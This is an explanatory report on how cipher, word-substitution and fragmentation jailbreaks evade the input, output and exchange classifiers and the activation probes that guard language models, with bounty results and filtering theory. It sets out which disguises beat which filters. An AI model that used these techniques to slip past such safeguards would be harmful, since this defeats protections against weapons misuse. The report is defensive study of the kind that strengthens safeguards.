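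Nikolić and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about stronger models, finding the tax about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The studies may disagree because they tested different attacks. If a second model rewrites a question and loses a detail, even a very capable model can't recover it. A cipher preserves every detail for a model that can read it, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study used ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

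Another comparison supports the view that decoding causes much of the loss. One of the strongest attacks in the study added machine-generated text but left the question readable, and under it Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy.

The remaining losses were uneven. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 97.0% on a benchmark of long, multi-step molecular cloning problems, but only 73.2% under the jailbreaks. A typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each of these problems.

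Most of this evidence concerns the damage done by having to read a disguised request. The catalogue of jailbreaks marks only six of the 19 ciphers as also disguising the answer, and Zhu and colleagues report no separate average for those six. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of disguising the answer, because they use different ciphers. Disguising the request in Base64 or Morse barely damaged the stronger models' answers, while some other ciphers remained difficult for every model, whether or not the answer was also disguised.

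The scoring also favours writing in plain text. Each jailbreak's score is the best result from ten ways of prompting the model. On Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the method that most often gave the best result had the model write out the whole question in plain text before answering. The model then gave a multiple-choice letter, also in plain text, in reply to a second message. An attacker who had to hide the answer from an output classifier could not use this method as it stands, because the decoded question would appear in the output. The 7.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what such an attacker would lose.

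### Reasoning in cipher

Copying a finished recipe into a cipher is a different task from working one out in that cipher. Suppose a user asks the baking model to scale a two-loaf recipe up to seven loaves. If the model can do the arithmetic in English first, it then has to encode only the results, but if it must write every step in cipher, it has to calculate and encode at the same time.

In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), Guo, Sleight and Roger tested models that wrote their reasoning in cipher. According to Zhu and colleagues, the models struggled to reason this way even though they could translate the same cipher accurately, so poor comprehension can't explain the loss. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, which put other constraints on the words a model could use while reasoning, speculates that meeting the constraint competes for computation with solving the problem.

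Some of the newer study's results fit this. The researchers estimated how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing scores with and without it. Reasoning added about 1 point on a test of biological knowledge and about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the first and 21.8% on the second. But the study used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in the jailbreak tax from school problems to competition mathematics, although both require reasoning.

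Disguising the answer could do much less damage if the model thinks in English before it replies, since it only has to encode the final text. Maximum thinking reduced Opus 4.6's loss on GPQA Diamond from 17% to 6%. However, those tests don't isolate the effect of encoding the answer, and thinking could also have helped the model decode the request.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to testing sustained writing in cipher. They gave biology research tasks to an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without safety refusals. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text. The researchers then gave it examples of coded work and told it to keep its reasoning, its messages to helper agents and its final output in cipher, which left only its web searches readable.

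Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6% on 30 tasks. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer benchmarks. Among the ciphers, ROT13 lowered the score by only 1.7%, which would leave about 58%, while Morse code lowered it by 60.7%, which would leave about 23%. Morse had barely lowered the stronger models' scores on single questions, so an encoding that a model reads easily can still be very damaging when the model has to work in it for a long time.

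The 40% average includes the four attacks without ciphers, one of which lost 75.6%, so it doesn't measure the damage done by ciphers alone. The agent also kept only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns in cipher, depending on the encoding, so even the Morse result comes from an agent that wrote some of its work in plain English.

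## Which disguise gets past a filter that reads only one side?

Of the four cases set out at the start, only two-sided obfuscation hides plain text from both the input filter and the output filter. Disguising only one side leaves plain text for the other filter to check.

### What each filter can catch

This result depends on whether the filters can decode disguised text. The table is based on the assumption that each filter perfectly recognizes baking in text it can read and lets through any text it can't.

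| Disguise | Input classifier, can't decode | Output classifier, can't decode | Input classifier, can decode | Output classifier, can decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| Request in cipher | misses | catches | catches | catches |
| Answer in cipher | catches | misses | catches | catches |
| Both in cipher | misses | misses | catches | catches |
| Word substitution in both | may notice the list | misses | catches | misses |

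An attack gets through only if both filters miss it. Among the ciphers, this happens only when the request and the response are both disguised and neither filter can decode them. In the last row, decoding helps only the input classifier, because the list needed to change "bricks" back to "bread" is in the request, which an exchange classifier would also see.

Real filters also make mistakes on plain text. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an attack passes both is

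P(passes) = (input classifier's miss rate) × (output classifier's miss rate)

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each independently miss 5% of harmful plain text and 90% of harmful cipher text. An undisguised exchange then gets past both filters 0.25% of the time, a one-sided disguise 4.5% of the time and a two-sided disguise 81% of the time. A single filter reading a disguised side would miss 90%, so adding the second filter helps a lot against a one-sided disguise but very little against a two-sided one.

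An input classifier that can't read the cipher may still stop the two-sided attack by blocking a plain-text instruction to reply in it.

### Safeguards before and after the model

Maskey and colleagues tested input-side obfuscation by having GPT-4o decipher harmless texts, harmful instructions and harmful responses, with six safeguards added one at a time. Safeguards that checked the request received cipher text, while those that checked the answer received plain English.

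Two of the safeguards work on the form of the request. A perplexity filter blocks text that a small language model, here GPT-2, finds too improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives token i after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Re-tokenization splits the request into smaller pieces than usual, in the hope of breaking up a harmful pattern.

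Self-Reminder adds a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to behave responsibly, but Maskey and colleagues list it among the safeguards applied after the model. Self-Examination has GPT-4o judge whether the text it has just written is harmful. Llama Guard is a separate filter built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the researchers tested it both before and after the model.

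The table shows the share of texts that GPT-4o deciphered exactly, averaged over the four easy ciphers. A good safeguard would lower the values in the last column without changing those in the first.

| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Re-tokenization | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
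| Llama Guard on the request | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Self-Examination | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Llama Guard after the model | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The perplexity filter cut all three columns by almost half, so it was detecting the cipher rather than the content. It blocked harmless Caesar texts too, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on them from 90% to 10%. Morse code passed the filter whether or not it was harmful, probably because long runs of dots and dashes are easy for GPT-2 to predict.

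Re-tokenization was worse because it cut accuracy on harmless Morse texts from 86% to 29% but left accuracy on harmful Morse responses at about 90%. The harmful responses in the data set are mostly short openings, which may be easier to guess from fragments, but that explanation wouldn't make the method more useful as a safeguard.

The two Llama Guard rows are the closest test of the main result. When the filter checked only the request, it changed almost nothing, as expected, since it can't read the cipher. When it ran after the model, it read both the request and the answer, which strictly makes it an exchange classifier. In this setup, it cut exact decipherments of harmful instructions by 88% and of harmful responses by about 74%, with no loss on harmless text. Because the request was still in cipher, most of this improvement probably came from reading the plain answer. Self-Examination,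 which read only the answer, did even better on harmful responses.

Both successful safeguards also blocked harmful instructions that GPT-4o had only deciphered. Deciphering a question such as "How do I bake bread?" doesn't answer it, and Maskey and colleagues count these refusals as excessive. The safeguards raised no false alarms on the harmless texts, but those covered subjects such as news and medicine, so this is weak evidence of how the safeguards would treat harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

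None of these tests had the model write in cipher. GPT-4o reads the Caesar cipher well enough that Self-Examination might still recognize "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" as a recipe, but the Llama Guard result suggests that a small separate filter would not.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained the first Constitutional Classifiers on text written by models. The "constitution" is a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A constitution for the baking model might permit the history of bread and forbid recipes. A model without safety refusals wrote requests in each category, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then altered these examples in many ways to make the filters harder to fool.

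The output classifier scores an unfinished answer at every token, and once the system has cut an answer off, it doesn't resume. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted during training from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far:

score at token t = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

One high score is then enough to end the answer, however innocent the next words are.

Sharma and colleagues list translations among the alterations used in their training data, along with paraphrases, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these. They don't name ciphers or encodings there, but the data probably included some. The attacks in their automated test used ciphers and translations, and they note that some of the test's alterations overlapped with those used in training.

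To test its input and output classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts based on ten questions about chemical weapons. It kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so that blocking attacks too garbled to work wouldn't count as a success. According to Anthropic's summary, the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with both classifiers in place. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000.

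The results aren't broken down by which side was disguised, but the output classifier did better on attacks that used alterations missing from the training data than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The alterations were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced weren't necessarily unusual, so the output classifier had no particular disadvantage. Many of the new attacks also damaged the model's answers, which may have made them look more suspicious. The first reason fits the second row of the table, because an unfamiliar disguise on the request does little to hide a plain answer.

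A smaller comparison added the classifiers one at a time. On a sample of prompts written by people who had tried to break an earlier prototype, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The input classifier therefore stopped about 86% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The comparison didn't test an output classifier alone, so it doesn't show which classifier is more effective. The success rate was low even without classifiers, probably because many of the attackers had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for the same thing.

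Human attackers found the gap predicted in the table. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week, and 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four got answers to all eight test questions, one with a method that Anthropic called universal. Anthropic says the most successful strategies included replacing sensitive words with harmless ones and using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier. The input classifier had been trained to block requests for coded answers, so some of those requests must have got past it. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for each strategy, and its list also includes role-play, so these attacks may have combined several methods.

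### Do filters find harmful answers harder to recognize?

The table treats the input and output classifiers as equally good at reading plain text. Evaluations in other languages test that assumption, and at first sight the filters do much worse on answers. Most evaluations report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

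F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*SingGuard* (2026) introduces a filter of that name and compares a range of filters on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of conversations in 17 languages. In *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested 11 existing filters on the same set. All 11 scored lower on responses than on requests, by an average of 17 points out of 100.

Much of the gap comes from the data. About 43% of the requests in *SingGuard*'s test are harmful, but only about 18% of the responses, going by its published accuracy, precision and recall. When harmful texts are rarer, the same rate of false alarms lowers precision and with it F1. If π is the harmful share, R is recall and f is the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then

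precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate each filter's score on responses if 43% of them were harmful and the filter's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same.

| Filter | F1 on requests | F1 on responses | Estimated F1 on responses, 43% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
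| GPT-5.1 used as a filter | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The gap disappears or reverses for the first three filters, but WildGuard wrongly flags about 20% of harmless responses, compared with 2% of harmless requests.

Results on other data sets also suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On Nemotron, a second multilingual set, the same 11 filters in *BabelSafe* had an average gap of only 4 points. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts, *SingGuard* reports higher scores for responses than for requests. However, about 95% of the RTP-LX responses are harmful, so the strict version of Qwen3Guard could score 0.96 while wrongly flagging most of the few harmless ones.

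Harmful answers can still be harder to recognize than harmful requests when the answers are subtle. Zhao, Chen and colleagues built a test in 13 language settings, with responses deliberately close to the line between allowed and forbidden. The best existing filter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, caught 72% of the harmful requests phrased as professional enquiries but only 44% of the harmful responses, with almost no false alarms on either. In the baking example, such a response would give all the quantities in a discussion of industrial dough handling without using the word "recipe".

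A filter's performance can vary more between languages than between requests and responses. The filter introduced in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Thai and Hindi aren't rare languages, and PolyGuardPrompts contains none of the languages that had worked best against GPT-4, such as Zulu. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 score of 1.9 out of 100 on hateful text in Tamil and AWS Bedrock's filter had 1.0, so Tamil hides text from these filters much as a cipher would. Wider language coverage may not fully solve this, since *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the training data of newer filters relies heavily on machine translation from English.

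These response scores are also weaker evidence about output classifiers than they appear. SingGuard and HaloGuard 2.0 both read the request together with the response, and a filter that does this can rely mainly on the request. An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did so. Its developers tested it on 332 pairs of responses, one harmful and one harmless, to the same prompts. It classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, and usually flagged both or neither. It typically flagged the harmful responses 40 tokens before anything harmful appeared. Such a filter could do well on ordinary tests but fail when the request is in cipher, even if the response is in plain text.

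### Blocking everything encoded

A developer could avoid the decoding problem by blocking any text that looks encoded. Anthropic partly does this by instructing its input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden message means, and any conversation too obfuscated to understand.

The rule seems to add few refusals on average, since the system that used it refused only 0.38% more ordinary conversations. (The earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic, but its developers had put robustness ahead of usefulness throughout, so the rule on ciphers doesn't explain all of those refusals.) A small average increase can still affect a small group severely. If one conversation in 500 contains encoded text and a filter blocks them all, total refusals rise by only 0.2 percentage points, but people who need help with encoded text can't use the model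 for it. If one in a hundred of those conversations is an attack, the filter blocks 99 legitimate conversations for each attack it stops.

A filter that flags unintelligible text would most obviously hurt programmers. Base64 appears in email attachments, web pages and login tokens, and a programmer may paste in a string of it to find out why a program fails. The filter could flag that string even though the programmer isn't trying to teach the model a code. The crude perplexity filter in Maskey and colleagues' test stopped nearly all harmless deciphering of Caesar-cipher texts.

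A rule against unintelligible text is harder to justify when the text is in a rare language. An ordinary translation request such as "Translate this bread recipe into Zulu" has the same form as output-side obfuscation, since it asks in plain text for an answer in a rare language. A translator could work without the model, but someone who speaks only Zulu would lose access to it altogether. The rule would most affect speakers of the languages the filter reads worst. Even without such a rule, HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless responses in Hindi, compared with 4.7% in English.

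Attack success rates don't capture any of this. A test of a blocking rule would need harmless counterparts to its harmful texts, like those that Zhang and colleagues and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) use to test models. For example, it could pair a Base64 question about bread with a Base64 question about gardening.

The four cases suggest a less restrictive rule, which is to block encoded answers but allow encoded requests. This stops output-side and two-sided attacks, and an encoded request can only get a plain answer, which the output classifier can read. The programmer with the broken login token could still get an explanation in English. Someone who needed a string in Base64 would have to encode it with ordinary software, which is more reliable than a language model.

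This rule would work only for disguises that a filter can recognize as encodings. Extending it to rare languages would block translation and shut out the people who speak those languages. The rule also wouldn't stop word substitution, because a filter that reads only "shape the brick, let it rest, and put it in the kiln" has no encoding to block.

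## What changes when a filter reads both sides or the model's internal states?

The request contains the word list that an output classifier would need to recognize the brick recipe. A developer can therefore show the filter both the request and the answer, or examine the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic now does both, and OpenAI uses similar methods.

### Two weaknesses of separate filters

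In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two ways attackers got past the first Constitutional Classifiers. Some split a harmful request into fragments that looked harmless to the input classifier. Others had the model disguise its answer to evade the output classifier, sometimes in a way that depended on the input.

Anthropic says part of the problem was that the filters worked separately while the attacks linked the request and the answer. With the brick recipe, one filter reads the word list and the other reads the instructions.

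### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. If x′ is the text the user sends and y′ is the text the model returns, the two designs score the first t tokens of an answer as follows:

output classifier: score = f(y′₁ … y′ₜ)

exchange classifier: score = f(x′, y′₁ … y′ₜ)

The exchange classifier first scores the request alone, as an input classifier would. If the score is below the threshold, the model begins to answer. The classifier then rescores the whole exchange after each small batch of answer tokens. This table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.8.

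| Stage | New text | Output classifier's score | Exchange classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | the question and the word list | – | 0.40 |
| First batch | "Mix sand and water," | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Second batch | "shape the brick, let it rest," | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The word list alone isn't enough to block the request, but each batch of the answer fits a bread recipe better when "sand" is read as "flour". The system stops the model before the answer mentions the kiln. It stores its computations for text it has already read so that it doesn't have to process the request again when it scores each batch.

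This design can also catch a fragmented request late, because the model often has to reassemble the fragments in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the result tends to resemble the ciphers Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block.

A classifier that sees the request can use a word list given there to interpret the response, but seeing the request doesn't help it decode a cipher it can't already read. If it can't read Caesar text, seeing the request "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" beside the response "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" only gives it a second unreadable text. It might still block the exchange for being in code, under Anthropic's rule against conversations too obfuscated to understand.

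Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier by giving their ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the request, without special training, and it worked well enough. But a filter trained on requests might still rely mostly on the request, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. The paired-answer test that revealed the problem in HaloGuard would show whether the exchange classifier has it too.

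### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to attack each one. The attackers had to find a single strategy that drew detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details, and an answer passed if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that drew at least six passing answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

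Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about 53%, from 1.87 to 0.88 per 100,000 queries. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

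The counts are too small to show whether one system is more robust than the other. The exchange classifier received about 24.5% of the queries, so if the two systems were equally robust, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It would have two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. This calculation also assumes the vulnerabilities were found independently, but one attacker may have found several related ones.

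The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference mattered much, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

The exchange classifier was built on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the older system used a smaller model to check answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than from reading the request alongside the answer. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to test a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only answers.

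The published counts also combine every type of disguise, so they don't show whether the exchange classifier did better on input-dependent answers, where reading the request should help most.

Cunningham and colleagues set both the exchange classifier and the older pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the older pair 0.073%, so the exchange classifier wasn't simply stricter. Its main drawback was that it needed about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

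### What a probe can add

An activation probe is far cheaper because it uses numbers the model has already computed. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cunningham and colleagues joined the lists from all layers into one, hₜ, and trained a linear probe to turn it into an estimated probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts the weighted sum, called a logit, into a number between 0 and 1.

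The probe may detect meaning that is not apparent in the text. A model writing a correct bread recipe in which "sand" stands for flour has to keep track of the real ingredients somehow, so its activations probably carry information about flour and baking even though neither word appears in the answer. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations.

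A probe might not reliably detect harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir, because Ivanova found that a model's internal states barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. But Ivanova used a simpler measure than a trained probe and tested a different model, so we can't infer from this result how Anthropic's probe would perform.

#### Training on unfinished answers

The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose bread recipes are allowed, instructions for drying out damp pottery are forbidden, and both can open with "First, heat the oven". If half the training examples with this opening are bread recipes, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm before anything forbidden has appeared.

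Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't condemn an answer. They also weighted the training error at each position by how strongly the probe indicated harm there:

weight at token t ∝ exp(average logit at t)

If the average logit is −4 during the opening and 2 during the recipe, a recipe token gets about 400 (e⁶) times as much weight as an opening token. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without being penalized. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which is useful when one alarm can end the answer.

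Both changes reduced the attack success rate, and together they worked best. The combination also outperformed training on the highest score so far, the method Anthropic had used for its first output classifier.

The probe's training labels came from a separate classifier that reads text, so the probe could have learned to miss any disguise that classifier missed. However, the researchers got similar performance with labels based on which exchanges they had specified as harmful before generating the examples.

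#### Cost and accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the 27-billion-parameter version, with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe's figure excludes the operations that produce the activations, because the model has to perform those anyway to answer.

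A probe for Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. When the probe read activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, so the probe was probably catching some attacks that text classifiers miss. The researchers chose the best weighting for each combination using the test data, which makes the combined results look slightly too good, but an equal weighting did nearly as well.

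These exchanges also came from attacks made before the probe existed, whereas someone attacking a system with a probe can keep changing the prompt until it works. *Trojan-Speak*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, found that text filters alone are not enough when customers can fine-tune a model, and that activation probes help substantially.

### From one classifier to a cascade

Anthropic reduced the cost of running the exchange classifier by putting a cheaper filter in front of it. In the first version, a small exchange classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run, so the pair cost roughly 1/3 + 0.10, or 43%, of what the larger one would have cost on all traffic. With newer models and other savings, the total fell to less than a fifth of the original exchange classifier's cost.

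The final version uses a probe as the first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A positive logit points towards harm. If the talk of bricks misled the Haiku classifier into giving −1, but the probe gave 3, the final score would be 1.2, which still points towards harm.

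| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

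Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got passing answers to all eight questions. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, however, and the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 2.8 per 100,000 queries, above the rate measured for the older pair.

Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the older pair, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the questions, gave attackers the old ones with their grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. Those changes probably helped the attackers, so the improvement may look smaller than it was.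 But the last two systems also used newer classifiers, so the improvement can't be attributed to reading both sides alone.

Paid attackers may also miss jailbreaks that other experts find. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but a footnote in the paper reports that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found no universal jailbreak in the final system, but this is therefore weaker evidence of its robustness than it may seem.

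#### The cheap filter as a gate

A cascade fails differently from a pair of filters that both check everything, because an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of attacks and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then

P(passes) = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With both shares at 5%, about 9.8% of attacks get through, compared with 0.25% for two independent filters that both check everything.

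Developers can compensate by making the first stage escalate very readily, since an unnecessary escalation uses some computation but doesn't block the user. In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage examined roughly 110 exchanges for each one flagged. Escalating readily helps only if a disguised exchange still gets a high enough probe score to trigger an escalation.

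The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026, when the system scored conversations without acting on them. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all production traffic. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged could be lower.

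The summary also reports an 87% reduction in the refusal rate from the first system's 0.38%. The reduction is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% for the older pair in the table, and the two exchange-classifier systems before the final one refused slightly less often than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces the computation needed for filtering. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

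### What developers use now

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same two-stage design for blocking cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. Their combined verdicts determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges and on variations that imitate jailbreaks, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

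This first stage looks for a topic, so it escalates more conversations than a search for jailbreaks would. In the baking example, the probe would escalate every conversation about ovens, including one about cleaning them. The final decision is also deliberately cautious. In its account of the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models.

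OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. When a classifier detects such signs, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore causes a delay instead of a refusal. OpenAI uses these classifiers for higher-risk cases and trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

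All conversations also go through a two-stage scan. Fast classifiers, some based on activations, identify messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a model trained to reason about safety policy then decides whether to block the response. A third system reads the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. OpenAI built it to catch the model acting without the user's authorization, so it isn't primarily a defence against jailbreaks by users.

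OpenAI published separate figures for prompts and answers when it released GPT-5.6, the first model it protected with activation classifiers. The figures are the shares of high-risk cases that OpenAI's monitoring system caught in a deliberately difficult test.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

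If "overall" means that the system caught a case on at least one side, these figures show how much the second check adds. If the two checks missed cases independently, the overall rate would be 98.7% for biology (1 − 0.123 × 0.103) and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual rates are lower. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer catches less than one percentage point more than checking the answer alone, so the system apparently missed mostly the same cases on both sides. The figures don't separate plain text from disguised text, where the two checks might differ more.

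The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before release, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety model's reasoning and the exact policy, which ordinary attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, although its own searches found some that it then had to address.

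Google (2026) describes its safeguards outside the model in more general terms, as safety filters and conditional system instructions that identify, remove or steer content. That description doesn't show whether the filters read whole exchanges or the model's internal states.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also covers fragments spread more widely than those in Anthropic's January paper. A user can divide a harmful project into acceptable steps and carry them out in different sessions or even different accounts. For example, someone could ask the baking model's successor about yeast on Monday, kneading on Tuesday and, from a friend's account, oven temperatures on Wednesday. An exchange classifier that reads each conversation in full would still never receive the whole recipe at once. OpenAI therefore also tracks risk by account and can restrict or ban accounts with a pattern of escalating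 requests.

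## Can a filter weaker than the model ever be enough?

Tracking an account's messages helps only if the filter can read them. Wei and colleagues argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a model can read and write Base64 and its filter can't, the filter will miss both the encoded request and the encoded answer. Wei and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models learn to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text.

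A filter need not be as large as the model to match it at decoding. Ordinary software can decode Base64, so a small filter with a decoder attached handles that encoding as well as the largest model does. But the developer has to think of the encoding first, and models can come up with disguises themselves. When Wei and colleagues asked them to, Claude suggested Base64 and GPT-4 suggested Spanish written in look-alike symbols.

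In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% in a Caesar cipher. ShieldGemma, which is smaller, missed 79% and 92%. A decoder would remove most of the difference between plain text and cipher. The theoretical work concerns whether some disguises would defeat any decoder a filter could run.

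### A reversible code for any answer

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges the meaning of an answer from its text alone. They prove that no such filter can be complete, given three assumptions:

- Disguising an answer doesn't make it acceptable. If the rules forbid a bread recipe, they also forbid any transformed version that the user can turn back into the recipe.
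- The model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user describes, without mistakes.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Their proof uses sets of answers, but two answers are enough to show how it works.

1. Suppose the filter allows "Shape the brick" and blocks "Knead the dough".
2. Some reversible g swaps these two sentences and leaves all others alone.
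3. The model can apply g, so "Shape the brick" might be "Knead the dough" in disguise.
4. The user might know how to reverse g, so the filter has to block "Shape the brick" too.

The same steps work for every allowed answer, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything, even with more computing power.

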